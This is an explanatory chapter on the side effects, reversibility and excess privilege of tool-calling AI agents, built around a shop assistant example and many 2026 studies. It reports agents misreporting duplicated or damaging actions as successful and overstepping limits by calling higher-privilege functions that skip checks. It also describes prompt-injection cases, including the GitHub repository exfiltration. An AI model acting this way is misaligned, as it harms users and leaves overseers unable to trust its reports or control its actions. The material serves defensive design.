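Database writes can have hidden effects too, because many databases run extra code when a particular table changes. In the shop, a new address might trigger a confirmation email to the customer and a notice to the courier. The row is easy to restore, but restoring it sends another email and another notice. Writing the same address twice may also send two emails, even though the row ends up the same. `update_address` therefore gets good grades only if the developer ignores what the change to the table triggers.

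A timeout is even harder to handle. Suppose the planner calls `issue_refund`, the connection stalls, and the framework returns an error. The request may never have arrived, it may still be waiting in a queue, or the payment service may have issued the refund but its reply was lost. The planner gets the same error in all three cases, and if it tries again, Ana may get a second refund.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested whether agents repeat actions when services fail in various ways, recording 25,930 runs of nine recent models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Each task normally ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When the action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked the service's records first. When the request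 was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked the records, found nothing because the action hadn't happened yet, and sent a second request, after which both went through.

Records that update late can lead to more duplicate actions than having no records. When the strongest models had some way to check an action, they duplicated it in roughly 30% of the runs where the original had gone through or later did. When they had no way to check, the rate was 13%, because they usually asked a human operator. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Li introduced the faults on purpose, so these rates don't show how often duplicates happen in ordinary use.

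### Effects missing from the description

The planner reads function descriptions, not code, so it cannot account for the confirmation email unless the description or the result mentions it. The developer who wrote the description may not know about the email either, since someone else may have connected the email system to the database afterward.

Flawed function descriptions are common. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) sorts the flaws into 18 types under four main headings, including accuracy and completeness, based on a collection of more than 10,000 MCP servers. A description's accuracy also affects which functions models choose.

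Li also tested more directly how omitting information from function descriptions affects the duplicate rate. Some of the simulated services took up to three minutes to show new actions in their records, and the descriptions normally included this delay. When Li removed every mention of it, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%. Adding an explicit warning that an action was not safe to repeat didn't help, and the rate was 24%. Each comparison used only 216 runs, but the results suggest that developers should give the planner specific facts it can act on ("new refunds appear after three minutes") and not expect much from general warnings.

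### MCP's labels

Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each function. The software on the agent's side, called the client, can use them to decide how to treat a call. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains them roughly as follows:

| Label | Question | If missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the function leave its environment unchanged? | Assume no | Skip the confirmation |
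| Destructive | Does it delete or overwrite things, and not just add them? | Assume yes | Show a warning |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to call again with the same arguments? | Assume no | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties? | Assume yes | Treat the output with suspicion |

None of the labels covers whether a call can be undone, and the destructive label is a poor substitute. `send_email` is not destructive under the protocol's definition because it only adds a message, but a sent email usually can't be recalled. A function that moves a file to the recycle bin is arguably destructive, though anyone can move the file back.

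The protocol calls all four labels hints. Like a description, a label may not match the code, and a malicious server can label a function read-only when it deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for developers, says clients should never base decisions about calls on labels from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project's answer is that labels can inform warnings and confirmation prompts, but guarantees have to come from something like a sandbox or network controls.

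Developers can also mislabel functions by mistake. The shop's developer might label `update_address` idempotent without knowing about the emails. A label also applies to a function, not to a particular call, so a function that can run any database query has the same label whether the query counts customers or deletes them all.

Many servers have no labels at all. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random and managed to start 195 of them. Those 195 offered 2,766 functions, 58.8% of which had no labels. On every server with any functions, either all of them were labelled or none were. A missing label is therefore evidence about the server's author, but very little evidence about the function.

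*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines functions that can delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. It estimates that 70% of them have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server, with an uncertainty range of 43% to 88%. The paper also traces the default settings of 41 popular open-source programs and developer kits that connect agents to such servers. In 39 of these, the destructive label made no difference, because they either asked for approval with or without it or did not ask at all.

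This is hard to reconcile with the project's statement that confirmation prompts are the most common use of labels. The read-only label, which some programs use to skip a prompt, may explain part of the difference. The 41 also include no closed-source products, which may behave differently. In any case, a developer who adds a destructive label to `delete_customer` shouldn't assume that anyone will see a warning.

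### 290 reports of damaged files

Most of the public evidence about unwanted effects comes from coding agents, which work directly on people's computers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper for the operating systems conference SOSP, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. (YOLO mode is a common name for letting an agent run without asking for approval.)

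The 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 13 agents. Claude Code (97) and Codex (61) have the most, which may reflect popularity as much as safety. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

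Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. The impact figures come from the first two groups, and each row leaves out reports that didn't contain the information that row covers.

| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How it reacted | Carried on unaware 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
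| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Whether the user could recover | Not fully 40%, with substantial effort 29%, easily 31% |

The 40% consists of 23% where everything affected was permanently lost and 17% where part of it was. In 42% of reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets.

These shares don't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. They probably also overstate how bad a typical accident is, because users seldom report a file they recovered with one command, and an agent that notices and repairs its mistake leaves little to report. Still, the finding that most agents carried on unaware fits Li's result. Li's runs were not self-selected, and the agents nearly always reported success after duplicating an action.

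Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes, and often found several in one report. The model contributed to 168 of the 290. In 130 of those it took a wrong action, which the researchers divide into overlapping groups:

- In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to archive.
- In 50 it had the right goal but the wrong scope. One agent deleted all of a project's code when the user had asked it to delete only the files it had created.
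- In 27 it used a tool incorrectly, as when badly placed quotation marks turned one command into the deletion of an entire drive.

In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the agent had removed the instruction when it shortened the conversation to save space, so a model better at following instructions wouldn't have helped. Prompt injection played a part in 21.

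### A shell compared with named functions

The coding agents in these reports had a shell, a function that runs any text command on the user's computer with the user's permissions. A developer can grade `delete_customer` once, but can't do the same for a shell, because its effects depend on the command, its arguments and any files the command uses. Even a short command's effects can be hard to predict from its text. For example, `make build` runs whatever instructions are in the project's build file, and an attacker may have written some of them.

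Coding agents usually also have built-in functions for reading and editing files. The framework implements these functions, so it can identify which file each call will read or edit. With a shell command, the framework has only its text.

The figures from the file study therefore don't apply to the shop. The shop's planner has five functions, none of which can wipe a drive, and `delete_customer` takes one customer at a time, which rules out most errors of scope. A function that accepted any database query would make those errors possible again, as they are with a shell, but only within one database. The effects of the shop's functions are often harder to repair, though, because an email sent to Ana can't be undone by restoring a saved copy, as a change to a file can.

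### Dry runs

A dry run reports what a call would change without changing anything. For example, a dry run of `delete_customer` on Ana's record could return "would delete 1 customer and 14 orders". If the staff member only wanted to take Ana off the mailing list, the 14 orders are a good clue that something is wrong.

A dry run can report only the effects its developer programmed it to predict. If deleting a customer also makes the accounting system cancel an invoice, the dry run may omit the cancellation for the same reason the function's description does. The data can also change between the dry run and the real call.

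Developers often build previews as a parameter that the planner fills in, such as `dry_run` or `confirm`, so the planner can skip the preview. In a test by Yao and colleagues, a server deleted notes only if the call included `confirm=true`. When the user had asked for a deletion, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included it in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it. To make sure somebody sees the preview, a developer can let the planner call only the preview and leave the deletion to separate code that runs after a person agrees.

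### Staged changes

Staging means holding changes until the end of a task, then either releasing them all (committing) or discarding them all. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this. Edits to local files go into a private copy, which the agent can read as if the original files had been changed. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the edits and outgoing actions together, then commits or discards them all.

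Looking at the whole task can reveal problems that no single call would. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a log that contains an access key, summarises the log and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but together they leak the key. The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to produce such violations. An ordinary agent committed the violation in all 45, and Cordon stopped every one before it took effect. Because the researchers built the tasks around the risks that Cordon tracks, the result mostly shows that the mechanism works as intended.

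Staging gets awkward when later steps depend on the outcome of earlier ones. The shop wants to email Ana only if her refund went through, but a refund in the outbox hasn't been attempted yet. The planner can prepare both the refund and the email on the assumption that the refund will succeed, as long as the software that empties the outbox doesn't send the email if the refund fails.

### Snapshots and YoloFS

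A snapshot is a saved state that someone can restore. Changes take effect immediately, and restoring the snapshot removes them along with every other change made since it was taken. If the shop restores last night's database to recover one customer's record, it loses today's orders. Somebody can avoid this by copying only that record out of the snapshot by hand.

Programmers often rely on Git, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and that it stores its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

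Their own system, YoloFS, combines staging with snapshots. It sits between the agent and the computer's files and puts every change in a staging area, so the real files stay as they were. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot, and can return if going back was a mistake. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit anything itself. Because a snapshot cannot undo reading a secret, YoloFS also asks the user before a command reads from places likely to contain secrets, such as the user's home folder.

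The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, one command meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Some effects were visible in a short script, while others were hidden under several layers of scripts or inside a compiled program. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks without being told to look for it.

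In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and mistook them for part of the job. A deployment script, for example, copied the source code to its destination and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes. No users took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether they would have.

The result suggests that agents can correct themselves when they see what a command did. But the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. Building a large program can change thousands of files, and one wrongly deleted file would be much easier to miss.

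A second test checked whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex alone | 100% | 0.4 |

With YoloFS, Claude Code needed the user less than half as often, because changes inside the project no longer required approval. Codex needed the user just as rarely without YoloFS, because it ran commands in a sandbox and asked only when one had to run outside. But the sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it, which are the ones that the hidden effects in the first test destroyed.

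### Compensating actions

A compensating action is a new call that counteracts an earlier one. The idea comes from a 1987 database design called a saga, in which every step of a long job has a matching step that counteracts it. If the job fails partway, the software runs the matching steps in reverse order. *POLAR* describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating steps when it sets up the job, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent.

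Compensation doesn't restore the original state exactly. If the shop refunds Ana by mistake and then charges her card again, its balance is right, but she has two extra entries on her bank statement and perhaps an overdraft fee. For this reason, Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Compensation may also require more authority than the original task. To reverse refunds by itself, the shop's planner would need a function that charges customers' cards, and a planner with that function can do more harm than one that sometimes refunds the wrong item.

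*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs every call. When something fails, the software looks up a compensating function for each call in the log and fills in the arguments from the recorded inputs and results. If it can't find a compensating function, it treats the call as having had no side effects. That is correct for `find_order` but not for `send_email`. The software could take back Ana's refund and leave her with an email announcing it. It would be safer to treat a call as irreversible unless the developer has marked it as read-only.

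Compensation also needs a trigger. A failed call can be one, but a refund to the wrong Ana succeeds without an error. RAC lets users write their own checks for such mistakes, which would help only with the mistakes they anticipate.

Outside services could make calls easier to undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services provide an undo for each operation they offer and state in each response how long it remains available. If one service relies on others, the earliest of their deadlines would apply. Some cloud services might let a customer undo an action but not the payment for it.

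Any kind of undo is rare in agent research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store and manage their state, found it in 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only restore the agent's own memory or roll back a half-finished job, so even fewer works cover undoing effects in the outside world.

### Keys that stop duplicates

An idempotency key prevents a retried request from taking effect twice, but it doesn't undo the first effect. The agent's software attaches a unique code to a request and reuses it for every retry. If the payment service has already acted on a request with that code, it returns the earlier result without paying again. After a timeout, the planner can safely resend Ana's refund whether or not the first request went through.

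The software has to build the key so that retries share it and separate requests don't. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. Including the time period lets the shop deliberately make an identical payment next month. However, a retry just after the period ends gets a new key, so the shop may pay twice.

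Without keys, the planner can only check the records and perhaps wait. Li proves that this can't guarantee a single refund unless the service has a known maximum delay. If a request has been lost, the planner must eventually send another to finish the task. But the planner can't tell a delayed request from a lost one until the delayed request arrives, so a long enough delay will always produce a duplicate.

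Waiting works when the delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking avoided duplicates 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour avoided them only 84% of the time.

Keys worked much better. In Li's original set-up, only two of the eleven actions that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. When Li changed the services so that all eleven did, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs. Every remaining duplicate involved a first attempt without a key or a retry with a different one, and a framework could prevent both by managing the keys itself. A framework that retried failed requests without keys caused more duplicates, because it repeated actions before the model could check.

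### What cannot be undone

None of these methods can make Ana forget an email or make a leaked secret private again. The shop can still send a correction, or replace a leaked password so that the old one stops working. A refund to the wrong customer is only a little easier to undo, because if the customer has already spent it, the shop has to ask for the money back.

Any protection for such calls has to act before they leave the shop. The "undo send" button in some email programs works by holding each message for a few seconds. The shop could hold its refund emails for ten minutes, which would hardly matter to Ana and would give staff time to notice that hers was about to go to somebody else.

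## Too much functionality, permission or autonomy

When the planner deletes Ana's record instead of taking her off the mailing list, it has picked the wrong function, but it could do so only because a developer had given a refund assistant the ability to delete customer records. While the assistant has that ability, a vague request, a misleading description or an injected comment can all lead to the same deletion.

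The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common security flaws, calls this problem excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a large language model (LLM) lead to a damaging action, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". OWASP treats hallucination and prompt injection as triggers that lead the model to request a bad call, and lists three root causes that allow the call to do damage: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

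### The three causes in the shop

Excessive functionality means that the planner can call functions its job doesn't require. Suppose the shop's developer registered `delete_customer` while testing the assistant and forgot to remove it, though staff have never asked the assistant to delete a customer. OWASP describes a similar case, in which a team tries a plugin and stops using it but leaves it available to the agent. It also counts open-ended functions as excessive functionality, such as one that should run a single shell command but accepts others.

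A function has excessive permissions when its credential allows more than the function needs. For example, `issue_refund` only needs to return money from the account that receives customers' payments, but its key might work for every account the shop has, including those for wages and suppliers. OWASP gives the example of a function that only reads a database but signs in with an identity that can also change and delete rows.

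Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact call runs without an independent check. Suppose the shop needs `delete_customer` because some customers ask for their data to be erased, and the function's credential allows only deleting customer records. The function and the permission are then justified, but the planner's call still deletes the record immediately, without anyone confirming that it is the right one.

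OWASP illustrates the remedies with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A malicious message causes it to search the inbox and forward sensitive information to the attacker. The developer could have chosen a plugin that only reads mail, signed in with read-only access, or required the user to press "send" on every message. Any of these would have stopped the attack, but they don't protect equally well against other faults. For example, a bug in the read-only plugin could still send mail if the plugin had a full-access credential, but the mail service would reject the request if the credential were read-only.

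Some flaws fit more than one of these categories. `issue_refund` accepts any amount, so the planner can refund 3,900 euros for a 39-euro lamp. The developer can treat this as excessive functionality and have the function read the price from the order. Or they can treat it as excessive permission and ask the payment provider for a key with a spending cap. The price lookup is more precise, but the cap still works if the lookup has a bug.

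### Its place in OWASP's 2026 list

Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models to third in the 2026 edition, which came out in August. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity states the new rank in OWASP's announcement (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the same rise and gives the same definition and the same three causes.

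The rank mostly reflects a vote among practitioners, which counted for three-quarters of the result, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Incident data counted for the other quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. Prompt injection came first overall but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Bargury says the vote and the incident data agree more clearly on excessive agency than on any other risk. That makes its third place more credible, but it doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counted the deployments where nothing went wrong.

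### Permission and authority

A credential's list of permissions is a poor guide to a planner's authority, which can be greater or less than the list suggests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this authority "effective authority".

Suppose the shop removes `send_email` to stop the assistant from contacting customers. If changing an address triggers a confirmation email, the planner can still cause that email to be sent by calling `update_address`. It has the authority to produce the email without permission to use the mail system.

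The reverse happens with the payment key that works for every account. If the code of `issue_refund` always uses the customer account, the planner can't access the wages, whatever arguments it supplies. The planner then has less authority than the key allows. But a developer who later adds an `account` parameter to handle refunds from a second shop will also give the planner access to the wages, without changing any permissions.

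The computer scientists Miller and Shapiro criticised security analyses for examining only how access rights are arranged, when programmers also write programs that control access. A planner agent's functions are such programs, so a developer has to inspect both the credentials and the functions' code.

### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to use its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output.

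UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* describe a compiler that updated the system's billing file, which ordinary users had no permission to change. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to it and, since it could, let it overwrite the bills.

The access check worked as designed. The administrator had given the compiler permission to update the billing file, and the user had given it permission to write in the user's directory. When the compiler opened a file, nothing indicated which permission it should use. One remedy is to have the user open the output file and pass the compiler a handle to it. A user who can't open the billing file then can't pass the compiler a handle to that file.

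Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that every agent built on a language model is a confused deputy "by construction", because natural language doesn't specify who is authorised to do what. The comment on Ana's order is an example, since the stranger who wrote it can't change her address but the assistant can. The article is right that any such agent can be confused, but the agent is a confused deputy only if it can do something that the least trusted person sending it text can't.

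A confused deputy can occur without an injected instruction. Suppose a temporary worker in the shop isn't allowed to delete customer records, but the assistant signs in with the manager's credential. The worker can ask the assistant to delete one. OWASP recommends running functions with the permissions of the person making the request. That would stop the worker but not the instruction in the comment on Ana's order, because the staff member who asked for the refund is allowed to change addresses.

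Not every bad call is a confused deputy problem. When the planner refunds the wrong Ana, it is acting for the staff member whose authority it uses, but it gets the details wrong. Checking more carefully who made the request would not prevent this mistake.

### Forty functions for a job that needs two

Parkinson and colleagues' main example of excess authority is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server and signs in with a classic access token. Such a token can carry the `repo` permission, which covers every repository the user can access and lets the agent use about 40 functions, 16 of which can write data.

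In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, a user with access to 50 repositories asks the agent to summarize the open issues in one of them. The task needs only two read-only functions on that repository. If all 40 of the agent's functions worked on all 50 repositories, it would have 2,000 combinations of function and repository. The true number is probably lower, since some functions may not act on repositories. If the developer hid the unnecessary functions, the agent could still use the remaining two on the other 49 repositories.

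Security researchers at Invariant Labs reported in 2025 that an attacker could exploit this by placing a malicious instruction in a public repository. The instruction could steer the agent into reading the user's private repositories and publishing their contents. The agent had the user's own permissions, so a check on whether the user could read those repositories would have passed.

A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack. It would also have failed on the next request, because fixing a broken build requires permission to write code, and the request after that might concern another repository. People use broad tokens because creating a new token for each job is a nuisance and a broad one works every time.

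### Harmless alone, dangerous together

The GitHub attack combines three operations that programmers ordinarily want from an assistant: reading public issues, reading their private code and opening pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. The combination is dangerous because the issues can contain an attacker's instruction, the private code is worth stealing, and a pull request on a public repository can publish it. Parkinson and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison, who calls this combination of untrusted content, private data and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

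The shop's assistant has the same combination with only two functions. `find_order` returns the customer's personal details along with a comment that a stranger may have written, and `send_email` can send text to any address. Neither function would look alarming in a review. Even if the shop deleted the other three functions, including `delete_customer`, the assistant could still leak customers' details.

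Ana's refund needs both of these functions, so removing unneeded functions isn't always enough. The shop can instead narrow one of them. If `send_email` took an order number and emailed only that order's customer, a comment could still affect what Ana reads but couldn't cause her details to be sent to a stranger.

Holding the permissions at different times doesn't solve the problem either, because the contents of a private file stay in the conversation after the agent's permission to read it expires. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose tracking the kinds of permission an agent has held since its session began. In a simulated attack they describe, the software withdraws the agent's access to private repositories but continues to block public pull requests until the session ends. The rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. For such cases,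 they suggest an exception approved by the owner, or a trusted step that removes sensitive material and hands the rest to a new session.

### An internal helper that became a function

The excess can also come from the framework. In early 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Semantic Kernel (CVE-2026-25592). The framework includes a plugin that lets an agent run Python code in a cloud sandbox. Helper functions on the agent's own computer move files into and out of the sandbox.

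A programmer offers a function to the model by marking it with an attribute, a short tag above the code. Somebody had accidentally put this tag on the helper that downloads files, so the framework let the model call the helper and set its parameters. One parameter determined where on the computer the file would be saved, and no code checked the location. The model, or anyone who could influence its output through prompt injection, could choose where to write a file outside the sandbox.

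MITRE's official record, *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. An assessment dated 9 February lists no exploitation. The flaw affected the .NET version of the framework before release 1.71.0.

Microsoft fixed the flaw by removing the attribute, so the model can no longer call the helper, though a developer's own code still can. It also added a check that the chosen location is inside a permitted folder. For developers who couldn't upgrade immediately, the workaround suggested in MITRE's record was a filter that checks the location before the call runs.

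The plugin needed the helper, so a reviewer would have had to ask whether the planner needed to call it, not just whether the software used it. Developers who used the plugin would not have found the excess function in their own code. It would have appeared in the list of schemas that the framework sends to the model, which shows what the planner can request, regardless of who wrote it. Microsoft advises treating any parameter the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. For the shop, that includes the refund amount and the email address as well as parameters that look technical.

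### Whether planners choose the narrower function

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planners leave excess authority unused. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks, each with three lower-privilege functions and three higher-privilege ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the planner never needs a higher-privilege function. Two models checked this for every task, then two human reviewers did, and a third reviewer settled disagreements.

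The tasks come from eight fields, including business, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. A higher-privilege function might use administrator rights, skip an approval step, affect more users than necessary, make a permanent change where a temporary one would do, or expose extra data.

Every lower-privilege function fails on its first call with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection, and works if the planner tries again. The planner has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count its behaviour as over-privileged if it calls a higher-privilege function before trying all three lower-privilege ones. In one run, a user asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The first function was briefly unavailable and returned an error message with an instruction to retry. The model instead called an administrator's function that enrolled the student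 without the usual checks.

The table shows how often each of the eleven models in the main test did this. The overall figures are calculated from the paper's results for each type of risk.

| Model | Overall | Where the excess was skipping a safety check | Where the excess was affecting more users or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
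| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Six models exceeded 30%. Size is a poor predictor. The two worst models are small, but Qwen3.5-397B did much worse than several other large models.

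Failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege function immediately in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one lower-privilege function and in 35 more after trying two. Every lower-privilege function in the test fails at first, so the overall rates are probably higher than they would be when the shop's systems are working, and more relevant to when they are failing. If `issue_refund` times out and the planner also has an accountant's function for adjusting balances, it may well try that next and pay Ana twice.

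Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of improving the models. They began with AgentAlign, an existing form of safety training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It worked for its own purpose but did little for privilege:

| Model | Harmfulness score before and after | Over-privileged use before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

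This makes sense, because enrolling a student is a harmless request, and training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to carry out harmless ones with less authority.

Next they instructed the model in its prompt to prefer minimal privileges, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same privilege level before trying a higher one. This reduced over-privileged use, but the reduction was smaller once functions began to fail, which is when most over-privileged use happens.

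Training specifically on privilege worked better. Small Qwen models were first trained on 1,994 examples of good behaviour, then by reinforcement learning on other tasks. Finishing a task with only lower-privilege functions earned the highest reward, and using a higher-privilege function too early earned a penalty. Over-privileged use by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it trained to reason at length ended at 18.9%. Scores on general tests barely changed. The largest loss was about three points, on a test of choosing functions.

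Even so, the best of the trained models used excess privileges in nearly one task in five. In both the practice tasks and the test, each lower-privilege function failed once and then worked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to retry, which would help less when a service stays down.

The results don't cover the leading models of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the researchers tried their training only on models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The low rate for Claude 4.6 Sonnet suggests that newer models may do well when no attacker is involved. The test included no prompt injection, though, so it didn't measure how well a model's restraint would hold up against an attacker.

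### The argument for least privilege

The case for removing excess permissions has five steps:

1. Every planner sometimes requests a call it shouldn't.
2. A permission check outside the model gives the same answer whatever led to the request.
3. The worst loss a planner can cause is therefore the worst that its authority allows.
4. Removing a permission eliminates some of the things the planner can do and adds none.
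5. If no task needs the permission, removing it costs no usefulness.

Removing unused permissions limits the worst possible loss without hindering the planner's work. The planner can then cause only a smaller subset of the outcomes it could cause before, so the largest possible loss either falls or stays the same.

Removing a function may not reduce the worst possible loss. If the shop removes `delete_customer` but keeps a function that runs any database query, the planner can still delete every customer. Several small removals may achieve nothing until the developer removes the last way to cause that loss, so it makes sense to begin with the broadest functions and credentials.

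In its 2026 list, OWASP assumes that planners make mistakes. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Nobody has shown that any current model never makes mistakes, and a developer would need to be very sure that a future model never will before giving it access to the wages account.

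The claim about permission checks holds only if software outside the model enforces the permission. A line in the prompt telling the planner never to delete customers isn't a permission, because it relies on the planner to obey it, and the planner is what might go wrong. Every route to the resource must also go through the check. Parkinson and colleagues call this requirement the most demanding assumption in their proposal, since servers may keep old tokens and functions may contain credentials that nobody has listed. The exposed helper in Semantic Kernel was a similar unlisted route.

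The fourth step looks doubtful for permissions that undo mistakes. A planner that notices it has issued a wrong refund can't correct it without permission to cancel refunds. Removing that permission can make the average case worse, though it doesn't change the worst case, in which the planner never notices the error. Such a permission may look unused for months, so a developer who removes every permission absent from last month's log could remove it by accident.

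Developers can usually remove many permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Excess permissions can persist because the people who hold them rarely use them. A planner is less predictable, as shown by the runs in which models turned to administrator functions after one lost connection.

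### Errors inside the permitted scope

Least privilege doesn't help when a bad call uses only permissions that the task needs. A refund to the wrong Ana requires the same function and credential as a refund to the right one. Of the planning errors in the shop described earlier, such as inventing an order number or stopping too soon, only the accidental call to `delete_customer` depends on an unnecessary permission.

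A tighter permission can still limit the size of these errors. If the payment key allows refunds of up to 200 euros, a wrong refund costs at most that much, though a planner stuck in a loop could issue many. This doesn't reduce every loss. Parkinson and colleagues point out that limiting how much authority an agent holds, and for how long, reduces exposure but not harm, because leaking a secret takes only seconds. They would forbid authority whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use.

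### Lost usefulness

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects that restricting agents makes them worse at security as well as at their jobs. According to ReversingLabs, he argues that software can find and repair its own weaknesses only if it has enough agency. He also warns that security teams will respond to OWASP's advice by adding ever more approval steps, even though an agent behaves differently on each run and nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He would focus instead on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

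Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, replies in effect that nobody needs to predict the model's behaviour, because the rule about which records its credential can open stays fixed even though the model may act differently every time. A fooled agent that can reach only one record causes the shop a much smaller problem than one that can reach the whole database.

Hayes has the stronger argument about permissions that no task needs. An agent that repairs software needs permission to change that software, so least privilege allows it, but the agent has no need for access to wage records. Quick detection is also valuable, but it can't take back an email that has been sent or a password that has leaked.

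Maccherone's objection is stronger for agents with open-ended jobs. The shop can list what its assistant does and remove the rest, but nobody can write such a list for a general coding assistant, because almost every permission is useful for some request. If the owner grants the permissions for all possible tasks, the assistant has more access than it needs during each one. If the owner grants only a few, the assistant keeps stopping to ask for more, and users who want to get on with their work are likely to approve broad access. Granting permissions separately for each task avoids that choice in principle, but somebody has to work out what each task needs before the planner starts.

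## How often planners make errors

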